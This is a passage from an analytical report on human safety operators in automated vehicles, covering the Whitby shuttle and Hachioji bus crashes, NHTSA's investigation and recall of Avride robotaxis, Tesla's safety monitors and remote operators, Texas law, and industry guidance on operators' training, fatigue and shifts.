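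Japan's Automated Vehicle Accident Investigation Committee separately examined the collision to find ways to prevent a recurrence. In its report, *自動運転車事故調査報告書*, issued in September 2023, the committee stated that its purpose was not to assign responsibility. Its chairman, Suda (須田, 2024), explains in *原因究明と再発防止のための事故調査及び情報共有について* that the National Police Agency and the transport ministry commission the committee's work, which in principle covers vehicles at Level 3 and above. Investigating a Level 2 bus therefore seems to have been an exception, but a sensible one, because an experimental bus with an operator poses much the same problems of supervision whichever level the police assign to it. Toyota and the organisers had to decide how to restart the buses within five days, but the report came two years after the Paralympics had ended, too late to influence the service in the village.

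### The manual-mode crash in Whitby

The attendant in Whitby was 23 years old and alone in the shuttle. At about 3:50 p.m. on 16 December 2021, he was travelling south on Watson Street West when the shuttle went out of control, crossed the opposite lane, left the road and hit a tree. He was taken to a trauma centre with life-threatening injuries. The shuttle was part of a Durham Region Transit project. The agency said the shuttle was not in service at the time, and it suspended the service during the investigation.

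In January, police announced that the shuttle had been in manual mode before and during the crash, so the hazard protections designed for automated mode were off. Global News reported the same finding. Police also said that the attendant had left hospital and would probably recover fully, according to Today's Northumberland's *Durham Police*, which reproduces both police statements. Neither statement gives the shuttle's speed or explains why it went out of control, what kind of controller the attendant was using, whether he was wearing a seat belt or why he was driving manually.

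Manual mode probably allowed the Whitby shuttle to travel faster. Toronto was testing an Olli 2.0 at the time, and the City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Trial Case Study* gives that vehicle's limits as 20 km/h in automated mode and 40 km/h in manual mode. If the Whitby shuttle had the same limits, its attendant could drive it twice as fast as the company allowed in automated mode, which would roughly quadruple its braking distance.

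It is less clear that the missing protections would have prevented the crash. Toronto's Olli used lidar and radar to detect moving things such as other road users, and followed a path stored in a digital map. Such a system might not have braked for a tree, but in automated mode the shuttle should not have been heading towards one. The lower speed limit would have helped in any case. Uber's test car had the opposite weakness because its emergency braking was off in automated mode. In Tokyo, the bus's automatic braking stayed active while the operator used the joystick.

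Police notified Ontario's Ministry of Labour because the injured person was a worker. The ministry could have examined questions that traffic investigators may miss, such as the attendant's training, why he was alone and what his employer had told him about manual driving. It is unclear what the ministry concluded, and no public finding appears to explain the crash. Other companies running the same shuttle could therefore learn little about the crash except that the shuttle had been in manual mode.

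Toronto ended its own trial the following month. It had begun testing one Olli on the road in October 2021, without public passengers, on a four-kilometre route with speed limits of 40 to 50 km/h. The city and its partners said they ended the trial because several factors outside their control would have delayed the public service beyond its planned end in February 2022. They did not cite the Whitby crash, though the timing makes a connection plausible.

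During the trial, the city found it hard to assess every aspect of an automated shuttle without closed-course tests and a staged progression to the road. It also suggested that deliberately mixing manual and automated driving may be appropriate where a shuttle cannot handle the whole route. A vehicle limited to 20 km/h can be a nuisance on roads with faster traffic, and manual driving lets it keep up. But the Whitby crash is a reason to require the vehicle's protections to work in both modes before a service relies on mixing them.

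### Different safeguards for different people

A sharp stop puts the shuttle's passengers at risk even when it is the right decision, and a pedestrian's safety may depend on it. Programming the shuttle to brake more gently to prevent falls can therefore increase the danger to people outside. Seat belts reduce this conflict because they let the shuttle brake hard without throwing passengers to the floor, but an attendant who stands to get a better view of the road would still be at risk.

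People outside the vehicle need protection from the operator's mistakes as well as the system's. The Tokyo bus had stopped, and the danger came when the operator restarted it. Requiring the operator to wait until nobody is on or approaching the crossing would remove some of the guesswork. It would also slow the bus in a crowded village, where somebody is usually approaching a crossing, so the rule may be workable only with guides who can hold pedestrians back.

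The choice is harder for manual driving because attendants need it to move a shuttle around obstacles or out of danger. Making the controller easier to reach, as Keolis did after the Las Vegas collision, helps in an emergency but does not make routine manual driving safer. A low speed limit in manual mode would address the danger seen in Whitby and would barely hinder these maneuvers, most of which are done at walking pace. For longer trips without passengers, a company could tow the shuttle instead.

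On 29 August 2025, a bus on trial in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, was travelling in automated mode at about 20 km/h with a driver on board when it suddenly turned left and hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h. Three people had minor injuries. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025) identifies three technical causes: the software used an old position by mistake, the system turned the wheel sharply, and the collision-avoidance function did not work. According to an earlier Tokyo Metropolitan Government account, investigators found that the software error had existed since development and reproduced it in simulation.

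The city's remedies include a limit on sudden steering, an independent collision-avoidance function and advance training for the person it calls the "fail-safe driver". The steering limit would give that driver more time to respond. Independent collision avoidance could also protect against the driver's errors, provided it stays on when the driver takes over.

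## Robotaxi crashes with safety operators on board, 2025–2026

A robotaxi operator in the driver's seat can use the wheel, pedals and horn, which the Las Vegas attendant could not reach. Cars supervised by such operators still crashed repeatedly in Texas in 2025 and 2026. The clearest records concern Avride, which began in 2017 as part of the Russian internet company Yandex. Its robotaxis are Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric cars fitted with its own ADS. They have carried Uber passengers in Dallas since 3 December 2025, and Avride also operates in Austin.

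According to Avride's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, the Dallas operating area covers 9.2 square miles. Avride also states in the plan that neither deployment is designed or approved to run without a driver, and that an operator constantly monitors the vehicle's movement.

### Avride's crashes in Dallas and Austin

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride (PE26003), the first stage of a defect investigation. The opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), estimated the fleet at 200 vehicles and counted 16 crashes. In all 16, the automated driving system was driving with an operator in the driver's seat. The notice lists 18 report numbers because three of them are versions of the same report.

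NHTSA's investigators watched video of each crash. They saw Avride's cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for slow or stopped vehicles ahead or for vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked their lane. The agency wrote that this may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

The number of incidents later rose to 21. Avride gives that figure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the form it used to notify the agency of a recall in August. Avride says NHTSA cited 21 incidents when it opened the investigation, but the opening notice lists fewer. NHTSA asked about the same 21 in a formal information request on 26 June, so it probably added five between May and June.

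The table sorts 14 of the original 16 crashes by Avride's own descriptions of them.

| What happened | Crashes | Speed of Avride's car (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Avride's car changed lanes into another vehicle | 3 | 2, 7, 20 |
| Avride's car ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 3, 7 |
| Avride's car hit a stationary object or a parked vehicle | 2 | 14, 17 |
| Another vehicle entered or crossed the path of Avride's car | 7 | 3, 19, 20, 22, 24, 27, 30 |

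All 14 crashes happened in clear or partly cloudy weather, and Avride recorded every one as within its operational design domain, so the cars were failing in conditions they were designed for.

The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes* reports Avride's statement that its vehicles were mostly travelling at low speed and that other road users triggered many of the events. The crash descriptions fit the claim about other road users, since another driver moved into the Avride car's path in half of them. The low-speed claim is less well supported, because nine of the 14 crashes happened at 14 mph or more, and in three of them at least one vehicle needed a tow. NHTSA's *Report 31101-14509* (2026) describes a crash in which an SUV ran a stop sign and turned in front of an Avride car travelling at 19 mph, and both vehicles had to be towed.

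That SUV's driver was plainly at fault, but human drivers avoid many collisions that would have been someone else's fault. NHTSA counted a failure to slow for a vehicle entering the lane as a possible weakness of the ADS. An operator should also be well placed to catch this kind of hazard, because the vehicle is visible through the windscreen and spotting it requires no knowledge of the software.

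Avride's account of a crash in Austin is a less convincing excuse. According to NHTSA's *Report 31101-14070* (2026), a bus turned left from the wrong lane and cut off a pickup truck, which braked, and the Avride car behind hit the pickup at 7 mph. The bus caused the braking, but a following car is supposed to leave enough room for it. At 7 mph a car covers about 20 feet in two seconds, which is more than the usual gap between cars moving off from a traffic light. Once the pickup braked, the operator had little chance of preventing the crash. The operator could have intervened earlier, when the ADS was following too closely, but most operators would not take over for that.

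NHTSA's original count of 16 crashes included one injury, from a December 2025 crash in which an Avride car hit the open door of a parked pickup. The other party's insurer reported the injury a month later. According to NHTSA's *Report 31101-13612* (2026), Avride received no documents to support the claim, and in May it changed the entry to property damage only. The count omitted a more serious crash in Dallas in January, in which a car drove past a stop sign and hit an Avride vehicle travelling at 25 mph. Avride recorded a minor injury with hospitalisation (NHTSA, *Report 31101-13952*, 2026). It is unclear why NHTSA left this crash out, since it included two others in which a driver failed to stop properly at a stop sign.

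### Whether the operators had time to act

According to press reports in May, only one of the crash records mentions an operator trying to intervene. This is plausible, because at least 14 of Avride's 16 descriptions do not mention the operator doing anything before the impact.

A description that mentions no action by the operator is weak evidence that the operator did nothing. Avride's staff wrote only a few sentences about each crash and could easily have left out braking that began a tenth of a second before contact. Crash reports generally capture such detail poorly. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored how well 970 reports from California captured each collision. The average score was 0.97 for the broad circumstances and 0.48 for the finer interactions between the road users.

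Two Avride reports from outside the original 16 do describe takeovers. In NHTSA's *Report 31101-14652* (2026), the operator took over as the car entered a junction in Dallas and turned left instead of going straight as the ADS had planned. In NHTSA's *Report 31101-14142* (2026), the car had stopped on a crosswalk in Austin, and the operator switched off the ADS and began to reverse. A collision followed in both cases. Both operators seem to have been manually correcting an awkward situation rather than trying to prevent a crash that the ADS was about to cause.

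Two of the original crashes show how much the available time depends on the type of failure. The first happened at 11:47 on a clear December morning in Dallas. According to NHTSA's *Report 31101-13621* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph when its right side hit the left side of a dumpster at the edge of the road.

At 17 mph a car covers 25 feet per second. An operator who took two seconds to respond and then braked at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, would have stopped in

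25 × 2 + 25² / (2 × 22.5) ≈ 64 feet

A dumpster is large and does not move, so on most streets an operator would see it from much farther away than that. Steering would have needed even less room. The sides of the car and the dumpster touched, which suggests that the car was only slightly too far to the right, and a sideways acceleration of 0.2 g moves a car about three feet in one second.

The operator therefore probably had time to prevent this crash, but recognising that it was coming was hard. From the driver's seat, a car that will pass a dumpster with six inches to spare looks much the same as one that will scrape it, and the operator sits on the opposite side of the car from the gap. An operator who has watched the ADS pass close to obstructions all week without hitting them has some reason to expect it to do so again. Slowing down whenever the clearance looks doubtful would solve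 the problem but lead to many unnecessary takeovers.

The second crash happened at about the same speed but left much less time to react. According to NHTSA's *Report 31101-13616* (2026), an Avride car was travelling at 20 mph in the right-hand lane when it came up behind a parked pickup blocking the lane. The car began to move left, and its side hit the side of a van travelling in the left lane.

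If the lanes were 11 feet wide and both vehicles were centered in them, a car 6 feet wide and a van 6.5 feet wide would have been a little under 5 feet apart. The car would have reached the van in about 2.4 seconds if it drifted sideways at 2 feet per second, or about 1.2 seconds at 4 feet per second. These figures are illustrative, since Avride gave neither the lane width nor the car's sideways speed.

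Google's test drivers usually responded to an alert in about a second, but Avride's operator had no alert and first had to realise that the movement was a mistake. If the car drifted gently, an attentive operator holding the wheel could probably have steered back in time, but if it veered sharply, it would have hit the van before almost anyone could have corrected it.

But the operator could have seen the situation developing before the car moved sideways. The lane was blocked and a van was beside or near the car, so the ADS had to slow down and wait. An operator who braked then would have prevented the crash. Whether operators brake that early depends on their company's instructions. An operator following Uber's policy in Tempe, which was to wait until a collision was imminent, would have braked too late.

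The Autopian asked Avride about the crashes, but the company would not say whether its operators could have prevented them.

### The recall and its limits

In a recall report dated 19 August 2026, Avride told NHTSA that its automated driving system could veer, merge or change lanes without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. This could happen with little warning, whether or not the indicator was on, leaving the operator "inadequate time to intervene effectively". Avride attributed the problem to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

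This account partly suits Avride, because it directs attention to the software and away from the people the company hired and trained. It is also damaging, because Avride's plan for the emergency services relies on an operator who monitors the car at all times, and the company has acknowledged a failure that this operator often could not have corrected. The share of failures that operators miss usually depends on how attentive they are, but even attentive operators may fail to correct nearly all sudden swerves.

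The recall covered 223 vehicles, all owned by Avride. The company had already changed the software in three updates released between 5 January and 26 March. The updates restricted the cars' sideways movements and the lanes they could move into, and blocked lane changes when the ADS identified a possible conflict. Avride finished installing the last update on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation.

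A fourth release, in July, added a warning to the operator of a possible collision during a sideways manoeuvre. Avride had installed it on 60% of the fleet by 8 August and aimed to finish by the end of the month. The warning could help a good deal, because trained drivers respond quickly to alerts. It will help less if it depends on the same judgement as the manoeuvre, since an ADS that mistakenly classifies the next lane as clear would then give no warning. Avride did not state in the report whether the warning works independently.

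The recall also leaves out most of the mistakes that NHTSA saw on video. Only three of the 14 crashes in the table clearly involve the defect that the recall describes. The recall does not cover running into stopped vehicles or failing to slow for vehicles that cut in. Avride said in its earlier statement that it had made technical and operational changes in response to every incident from December to March, but the recall does not include the other changes, and the company did not describe them.

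Outsiders cannot easily check whether the software updates worked. NHTSA's *Report 31101-14150* (2026) records a lane change into a pickup at 2 mph in February, after Avride had released the first two updates, though the car may not have had them yet. Avride entered the software version as "v1.0" for this crash and the other 13, although it issued several releases during those months, so outsiders cannot match the crashes to the software. Its later reports are more precise. One from May (NHTSA, 2026) lists an Avride car changing lanes with release RC-03-27, issued after the remedy, but the car was apparently next to the collision and may not have caused it.

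A recent Waymo case is a reason for caution about software remedies. Waymo recalled its ADS in December 2025 because its cars sometimes passed stopped school buses, and reported that it had finished installing the fix on 17 November. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the reported installation date.

NHTSA has not announced a finding on Avride's other driving mistakes. The agency normally upgrades a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis if it wants to investigate further. None of the ten investigations that NHTSA opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026 was about Avride. It is unclear whether the preliminary evaluation of Avride is still open.

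### What crash counts leave out

Avride's 21 incidents do not show how well its operators supervise, because companies report crashes but not the takeovers that prevent them. The public record is consistent with Avride's operators having prevented another 21 crashes in the same months, which would mean they missed half of the dangerous failures, or 2,079, which would mean they missed 1%.

Avride is in the best position to estimate the number of dangerous failures. It told NHTSA that it had reviewed the incidents together with disengagement data and near-miss records. By carefully replaying the takeovers in a simulator, as Google's engineers did in 2015, Avride could estimate how many would have ended in a collision. It has not published such an estimate.

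Avride told The Autopian that its incidents had steadily become less frequent relative to its mileage, but it gave no figures. Even if it had, a falling rate would not show whether the operators were catching more of the software's failures, because crashes per mile also fall when the software fails less often or the cars drive on easier roads.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been on in the 30 seconds before impact. Of these, 1,437 involved light vehicles, 37 heavy vehicles, 15 shuttles and four Level 3 prototypes.

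A safety driver was on board in 95% of the light-vehicle crashes in the second half of 2021, but in only 11% of those in the first half of 2025. Companies drove many more miles without anyone on board, and driverless crashes came to make up most of the total. The share could have fallen this way even if supervised driving became no safer. Espeland states twice that the presentation makes no safety claims.

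Based on the percentages, about 400 of the light-vehicle crashes happened with a safety driver on board. In about 270, the ADS was still driving at impact. In about 90, the safety driver had deliberately switched it off beforehand, and in the remaining 40 or so it was off for some other reason. The 90 include takeovers that came too late or went wrong, and probably some crashes unrelated to the ADS. Takeovers that prevented a crash are not counted here either.

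The sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction contain an interesting contrast:

| Situation at impact | Test vehicle struck the other | Other vehicle struck the test vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver on board, ADS driving | 1 | 29 |
| Safety driver had deliberately switched the ADS off | 8 | 16 |

The test vehicle was the striking vehicle in a third of the sideswipes that followed a deliberate disengagement, compared with one in 30 when the ADS was driving. There are at least two possible explanations. Operators tend to take over when the car is already in trouble, so the second row includes situations that the ADS created. Some operators may also have caused collisions themselves, for example by steering away from one vehicle and into another. The totals do not separate the two explanations, but collisions caused by operators are easy to overlook when counting the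 failures they missed.

In the four years covered by the first row, companies reported only one sideswipe in which a supervised ADS struck a vehicle travelling in the same direction. In less than three months, Avride's cars hit a van, a heavy truck and a pickup while changing lanes; NHTSA's *Report 31101-13624* (2026) describes the truck crash. NHTSA's analysts might not have classified all three as sideswipes of this kind, and the mileage behind the two figures is unknown. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest a problem specific to Avride's software.

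One of the backing crashes that Espeland quotes resembles the Las Vegas collision. A test vehicle stopped in a car park because another vehicle was reversing towards it. The operator took over and reversed out of the way, which the Las Vegas attendant had been unable to do, but the other driver kept reversing and hit the car. The incident was counted as a crash even though the takeover was prompt and sensible. A similar takeover with a few more feet of space would not have appeared in the statistics.

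A company's crash count can fall because the reporting rules changed, which complicates comparisons over time. Until June 2025 NHTSA's order covered any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The agency then raised the threshold to something closer to what drivers report to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that only 22% of the crash involvements of Level 4 vehicles were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to police.

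Teoh and colleagues also estimated that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They limit this result to the driverless vehicles they studied, so it does not show that a less mature system with an operator on board is as safe. No comparable estimate exists for supervised tests.

### Tesla's monitors in Austin

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the employee on board, whom Tesla calls a safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat rather than the driver's seat. In September, Tesla moved monitors to the driver's seat for trips that used highways. In January 2026, it began running some cars in Austin without a monitor.

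A monitor in the passenger seat could not reach the pedals and could steer only by leaning across the car. Passengers' videos show commands on the central touchscreen to stop in the lane and to pull over. Monitors often rode with a hand on the door release, which some observers thought was an emergency stop, but it is unclear whether it worked as one.

A stop command would have been enough for some of the failures in Avride's cars. A monitor could have stopped a car before it reached the dumpster, though finding a button on a screen takes longer than pressing a pedal, and a car at 17 mph travels about 12 feet every half-second. In the collision with the van, stopping might have left the car across the lane marking with the van still coming. The operator needed to steer back into the lane, which a Tesla monitor in the passenger seat could hardly have done.

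A car that stops in a highway lane creates a serious new danger, which may help explain why the monitor moves to the driver's seat for highway trips. From behind the wheel, the monitor can brake moderately, change lanes or keep driving to the next exit.

Avride's record is a reason not to expect too much from this change. All its operators had the full set of controls and still did not prevent the crashes. An operator in the driver's seat can correct more kinds of failures, but still has to notice them in time.

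### Collisions under remote control

In July 2025 and January 2026, Tesla robotaxis in Austin had collisions while a remote operator was driving and a monitor was on board. Tesla uses remote operators to move cars out of difficult positions when the ADS cannot. These were therefore failures by the remote operators, and the ADS at most caused the situations that required their help.

In a third case, a Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential street in Houston, and the remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*).

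The Houston collision more likely happened because the remote operator did not see the stump, or misjudged how close it was, than because of network delay. Low objects near the bumper are difficult to judge on a screen, and a remote operator cannot lean forward for a better look or feel the car begin to tilt. Network delay was Navya's reason for not driving its shuttle remotely, but at 2 mph a car moves only about 18 inches in half a second. Even with a slow connection, a careful operator would have had time to stop for a stump that he or she had seen.

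A monitor on board can do both, and should have been a useful safeguard in July and January. But when a colleague is driving remotely, the monitor can easily assume that the colleague has seen the obstacle and knows what the car is about to do. The monitor cannot see the colleague's screen and may hesitate to interrupt a manoeuvre that looks odd but deliberate. This misplaced trust in a colleague resembles automation complacency.

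The main remedy is to change how the monitor and the remote driver work together. The company can make the monitor responsible for watching the space around the car whenever someone drives it remotely, and require the two to keep talking throughout. It can also tell the monitor to stop the car if in doubt, since an unnecessary stop at walking pace does almost no harm. It is unclear what instructions Tesla's monitors had in July 2025, or whether the company changed them before the second collision in January.

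After investigating how automated-vehicle companies use remote staff, Senator Edward Markey wrote to NHTSA on 31 March that the industry was "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators", and asked the agency to investigate remote assistance (Markey, 2026). Remote assistance includes driving by remote control and advising the ADS, which is all that most companies' remote staff do.

### What the redactions hid

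The public did not learn about the remote operators from Tesla's original crash reports. NHTSA lets companies claim parts of a report as confidential business information, and its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* includes a flag for claiming this for the software version, for example. Tesla claimed confidentiality for its written crash descriptions, so the published reports contained only standard entries, such as the date, city, speed and type of object hit.

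Avride's unredacted reports show that those entries can mislead when read without the descriptions. For the crash at the Dallas junction, NHTSA's file lists the ADS as "verified engaged", and only the description shows that the operator had taken over and turned left. For the crash involving the open pickup door, the entries show a car going straight and hitting a pickup truck, which could describe a rear-end collision in traffic.

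Outsiders reading Tesla's redacted entries would reasonably have blamed the ADS, or perhaps the monitor for failing to stop it. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could ask whether remote operators had an adequate view, how Tesla trained them or what the monitor was supposed to do. The public still did not know the cause of the first collision when the second happened in January.

Searching the standard entries would not have helped either. Walford reports that the Houston collision was the first for which Tesla entered the driver type as "remote", so an earlier search for remote-driving crashes by that entry would have found none for Tesla.

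Companies have a fair argument for keeping some technical details from competitors, since describing why the planning software chose a particular path might reveal how it works. But disclosing that a person was driving the car by remote control reveals very little about its design and completely changes how the crash should be interpreted. NHTSA could still act because it received the full text throughout, but the redactions kept researchers, passengers and the city from judging whether the agency should act.

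### What Texas required

Texas did not require a monitor when Tesla's service opened. Senate Bill 2205, passed in 2017, allowed automated vehicles on public roads with or without a person inside, provided they were registered and insured, met federal standards, could obey traffic laws and carried a recording device. Companies did not need a permit, and the act barred cities from regulating automated vehicles. Tesla therefore chose to put a monitor in each car and chose which seat the monitor would occupy.

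Texas tightened its rules in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807, which took effect on 1 September. The law requires a company to get authorisation from the Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, and to give the state a plan for emergency responders. Companies did not need the authorisation until 2026 because the department first had to write its regulations. Tesla apparently ran its first rides without a monitor before the requirement applied.

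The new requirement depends on whether the car has a human driver. An operator in the driver's seat presumably counts as one. A monitor in the passenger seat, who can stop the car but not drive it, does not fit the term well, so a company that uses such monitors would be safer applying.

Neither act sets standards for operators' training, hours or attention. The state also lets cities do little more than collect complaints. The City of Austin publishes a log of incidents involving automated vehicles, updated weekly, but the city does not validate the reports and leaves out incidents described only on social media.

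With an operator behind the wheel of every car, Avride could carry passengers in Dallas without asking the state to review its software or its supervision. The first public government review of either came from NHTSA, five months after the service opened and after at least 16 crashes.

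## The operator's duties and legal liability

An Avride operator in Texas works under no state rules on training, hours or attention. Some other states and countries have such rules, but the most detailed descriptions of the job come from the industry. SAE first issued its guidance on supervised road tests, J3018, in March 2015, three years before the Tempe crash. In the current edition, from December 2020, SAE added material from guidance that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium had published a year earlier. In August 2022, Waymo proposed a framework for managing operators' fatigue that gave more detail on monitoring and breaks.

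All three documents concern people inside the vehicle. SAE said in 2020 that too little was known about remote test driving to give even preliminary guidance, so Tesla's remote operators fall outside J3018.

### A shift under the industry's rules

The consortium wants employers to require candidates to have at least three years' driving experience, no serious traffic offence in the past three years, a clean drug test and a background check going back at least three years. Interviewers should look for people who are interested in new technology but not "naively confident" in it. In training, instructors should introduce faults on a closed course or in a simulator, but never on a public road, and refresher courses should repeat the exercise. This practice might counter complacency, but the consortium does not say how often operators should get it.

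A shift begins with a fitness check. The consortium asks the support team to confirm that the operator is rested and unaffected by medication or other substances. Waymo proposes a survey in which operators rate how sleepy they have felt over the past five minutes, from 1 to 9. If the rating is 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher, the operator and supervisor should consider a break, after which the operator fills in the survey again. Waymo advises employers not to use the ratings to judge performance, because operators would then claim to be more alert than they are.

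Even honest self-ratings can fail to show a lack of sleep, as happened with the shuttle attendants in Linköping. It would be simple to also ask operators how long they slept.

The crew then inspects the vehicle's tyres, windscreen, lights and batteries, and makes sure that the sensors are clean, unscratched and firmly mounted. Operators cannot see software faults, so the consortium has the support team confirm that each software update has passed its tests, including tests of whether it broke any existing functions.

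Managers should then brief the crew on software changes since its last test, the system's known limitations, the route, the weather and emergency procedures. The consortium asks for a briefing at least once a day, and before every trip if the software or assignments change often. Any change of crew, vehicle or trip restarts the whole procedure, including the briefing. The Chinese safety drivers lacked information they needed because they learned only roughly what each update had changed. An operator who knows that the latest release altered lane changes, for example, can watch for unusual sideways movements.

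The consortium wants the operator's hands on or near the steering wheel once the car is moving, but it gives no position for the feet. Uber's 2018 procedures required a foot above the brake pedal. Bringing a foot up from the floor might take half a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 33 feet. But holding a foot in the air is tiring, so an employer that requires it has to allow for rest. The consortium also prohibits personal phones, food, smoking, headphones and conversation unrelated to safety.

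The consortium trains operators to recognise the system's limitations and take control before a situation becomes unsafe, which is earlier than Uber wanted its operators in Tempe to act. Neither the consortium nor Waymo sets a maximum reaction time, which is reasonable because the time available depends on the failure.

Waymo also guards against unintended takeovers. An operator who accidentally taps the accelerator after hitting a pothole may switch off the automation without noticing. The car sounds an alert when control changes, and in Waymo's proposal it sounds a second one if the operator then seems inactive. If the operator still does not respond, the system can alert support staff.

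The consortium's baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the route, the maturity of the system and how much rest the operator has had. Operators should also feel free to stop whenever they need to. Data from Google's trial with its own employees in 2012 and 2013 suggest two hours may be too long. According to Waymo, 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes contained incautious behaviour, compared with 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes.

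Longer sessions offer more opportunities for a lapse, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the short sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the risk stayed constant, a session would have to last more than two hours to reach 66%:

1 − 0.89ⁿ = 0.66, so *n* ≈ 9.3 periods of 15 minutes, or about 2.3 hours

These employees had only two hours of training and were not professional operators, so the figures probably overstate the problem for trained staff.

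After each trip, the crew reports unplanned takeovers and their outcomes, odd behaviour by the system, and the traffic and weather. A separate team should review any new type of event. The car should carry instructions for dealing with the police and emergency services after a crash. SAE gives no guidance on collecting and keeping data because of the legal questions, but it reminds companies that recordings should be good enough to reconstruct a crash. Those recordings can also become evidence against the operator, as they did after the Tempe crash.

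The rules for returning to duty are looser. The consortium asks companies to define when an operator needs retraining, for example after breaking a rule or being away for a long time. It sets no minimum time off after a crash and does not say who decides when the operator is ready to return. Waymo recommends that employers reassess anyone with frequent or severe fatigue before letting them work alone, and give tired operators off-road work in the meantime. The off-road work makes it easier for operators to admit fatigue.

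### What only the employer can provide

Operators can put their phones away, inspect the car, watch the road and say when they are tired, but they cannot shorten the shift, add a colleague, reduce the workload or monitor their own eyes.

The consortium asks employers to have a written policy on working hours but lets them set the maximum. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for test operators and refers employers to US limits for other transport workers.

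| Workers | Limit cited by the consortium |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 8 or 9 hours of flight time, depending on when duty starts |
| Air traffic controllers | 10 hours |
| Drivers carrying passengers | 10 hours of driving |
| Drivers carrying cargo | 11 hours of driving |
| Railway staff who move trains | 12 hours in any 24 |

These limits are generous for a job that is mostly watching. Uber's limit before the Tempe crash fell within this range, and the company more than halved it afterwards. Waymo gives no maximum either. It suggests that employers who must change an operator's hours gradually move the start of the shift later rather than earlier.

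The consortium and Waymo give different advice on the operator's workload. The consortium says the operator's sole responsibility is safety and prefers that a colleague take notes. Waymo thinks having too little to do is also dangerous. If an operator has not interacted with the car for a while, Waymo's system can prompt them with a question about the driving conditions, which they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If they miss it, the system may prompt them again, and after a second miss support staff may call them or suggest a break. Operators can ignore any question if safety requires it.

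The 1993 flight-simulator experiment supports the consortium's view, but its sessions were short and malfunctions were frequent. A spoken question is also less distracting than Uber's tablet because the operator can keep looking at the road. Waymo's approach may therefore help on a long, quiet shift, although Waymo acknowledges that it improves alertness only briefly.

Waymo is also more sceptical than the consortium about putting a second person in the car. It proposes that new operators begin in pairs and later work alone with certain software releases. It found that a colleague in the passenger seat cannot see the operator's face clearly and may be busy with other tasks. Operators were reluctant to report friends or look tired in front of them, and some relied on the colleague to notice their fatigue.

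These are good reasons not to rely on a colleague to detect fatigue, but weaker reasons to remove the colleague. A second person may miss a drooping eyelid but would see a pedestrian or notice the operator watching a television programme. Waymo also saves money by having only one person in the car.

The consortium and Waymo differ most on live monitoring. The consortium prefers real-time warnings but lets a company review recorded data periodically instead. Uber had a similar arrangement before the Tempe crash but mostly did not carry it out. Waymo proposes a camera system that detects signs of drowsiness or distraction, alerts the operator with, for example, a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light, and then sends live video to several trained people. Each of them independently rates the operator's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Closing the eyes for two seconds, during which a car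 at 45 mph travels 132 feet, is a sign of the second-highest level.

The raters also watch videos of operators whom the camera has not flagged, without knowing which videos it selected. This helps Waymo find what the camera misses. Waymo suggests that the raters flag phone use too, although its framework mainly addresses unintended lapses rather than deliberate ones.

Waymo's operators work for contractors, which it calls transportation partners. The company that changes the software therefore does not set the shifts, and many of Waymo's recommendations on scheduling and retraining leave the decision to the contractor. A developer that wants these safeguards needs to write them into its contracts and check that the contractor follows them. Waymo's framework does not include figures on how often its operators fell asleep or missed failures under these measures, so it is hard to judge how well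 the measures work.

### Who checks compliance

Following these documents is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it, and none of them provides for inspections. The consortium describes use of its practice as "entirely voluntary", J3018 is a recommended practice, and Waymo calls its framework a proposal.

The consortium suggests that state officials ask companies for a summary of their operator training and compare it with the practice. This would help in a state that asks for nothing, but a summary describes only what a company intends to do. Uber's rules prohibited phone use in 2018, but an official who read them would not have learned how rarely anyone checked that operators complied.

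Independent audits could help more. In December 2021 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium reported that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited Argo AI's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. An auditor can check whether staff follow such procedures by sampling cabin video and shift records. But an audit of one developer provides little evidence about others, and a company with poor supervision is unlikely to volunteer for one.

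In July 2026 SAE International introduced a certificate for operators. Under its *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), approved examiners test an operator's skills and an independent administrator keeps a register of those who pass. Employers may use the certificate when hiring, and it could give operators proof of their skills when they change jobs. However, it does not cover working conditions, and training was not the main problem in the Tempe crash.

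A voluntary industry standard can still have legal consequences. In a US negligence case, an injured person can cite the standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a company can cite its compliance in its defence. Neither argument settles the case, but both give companies a reason to keep records of what they did.

### The case against Rafaela Vasquez

The crash happened in Maricopa County, but the county attorney's office had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. The law firm Jones Day (2019) links the conflict to a public safety campaign. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, agreed only to review the evidence and decide whether to bring charges.

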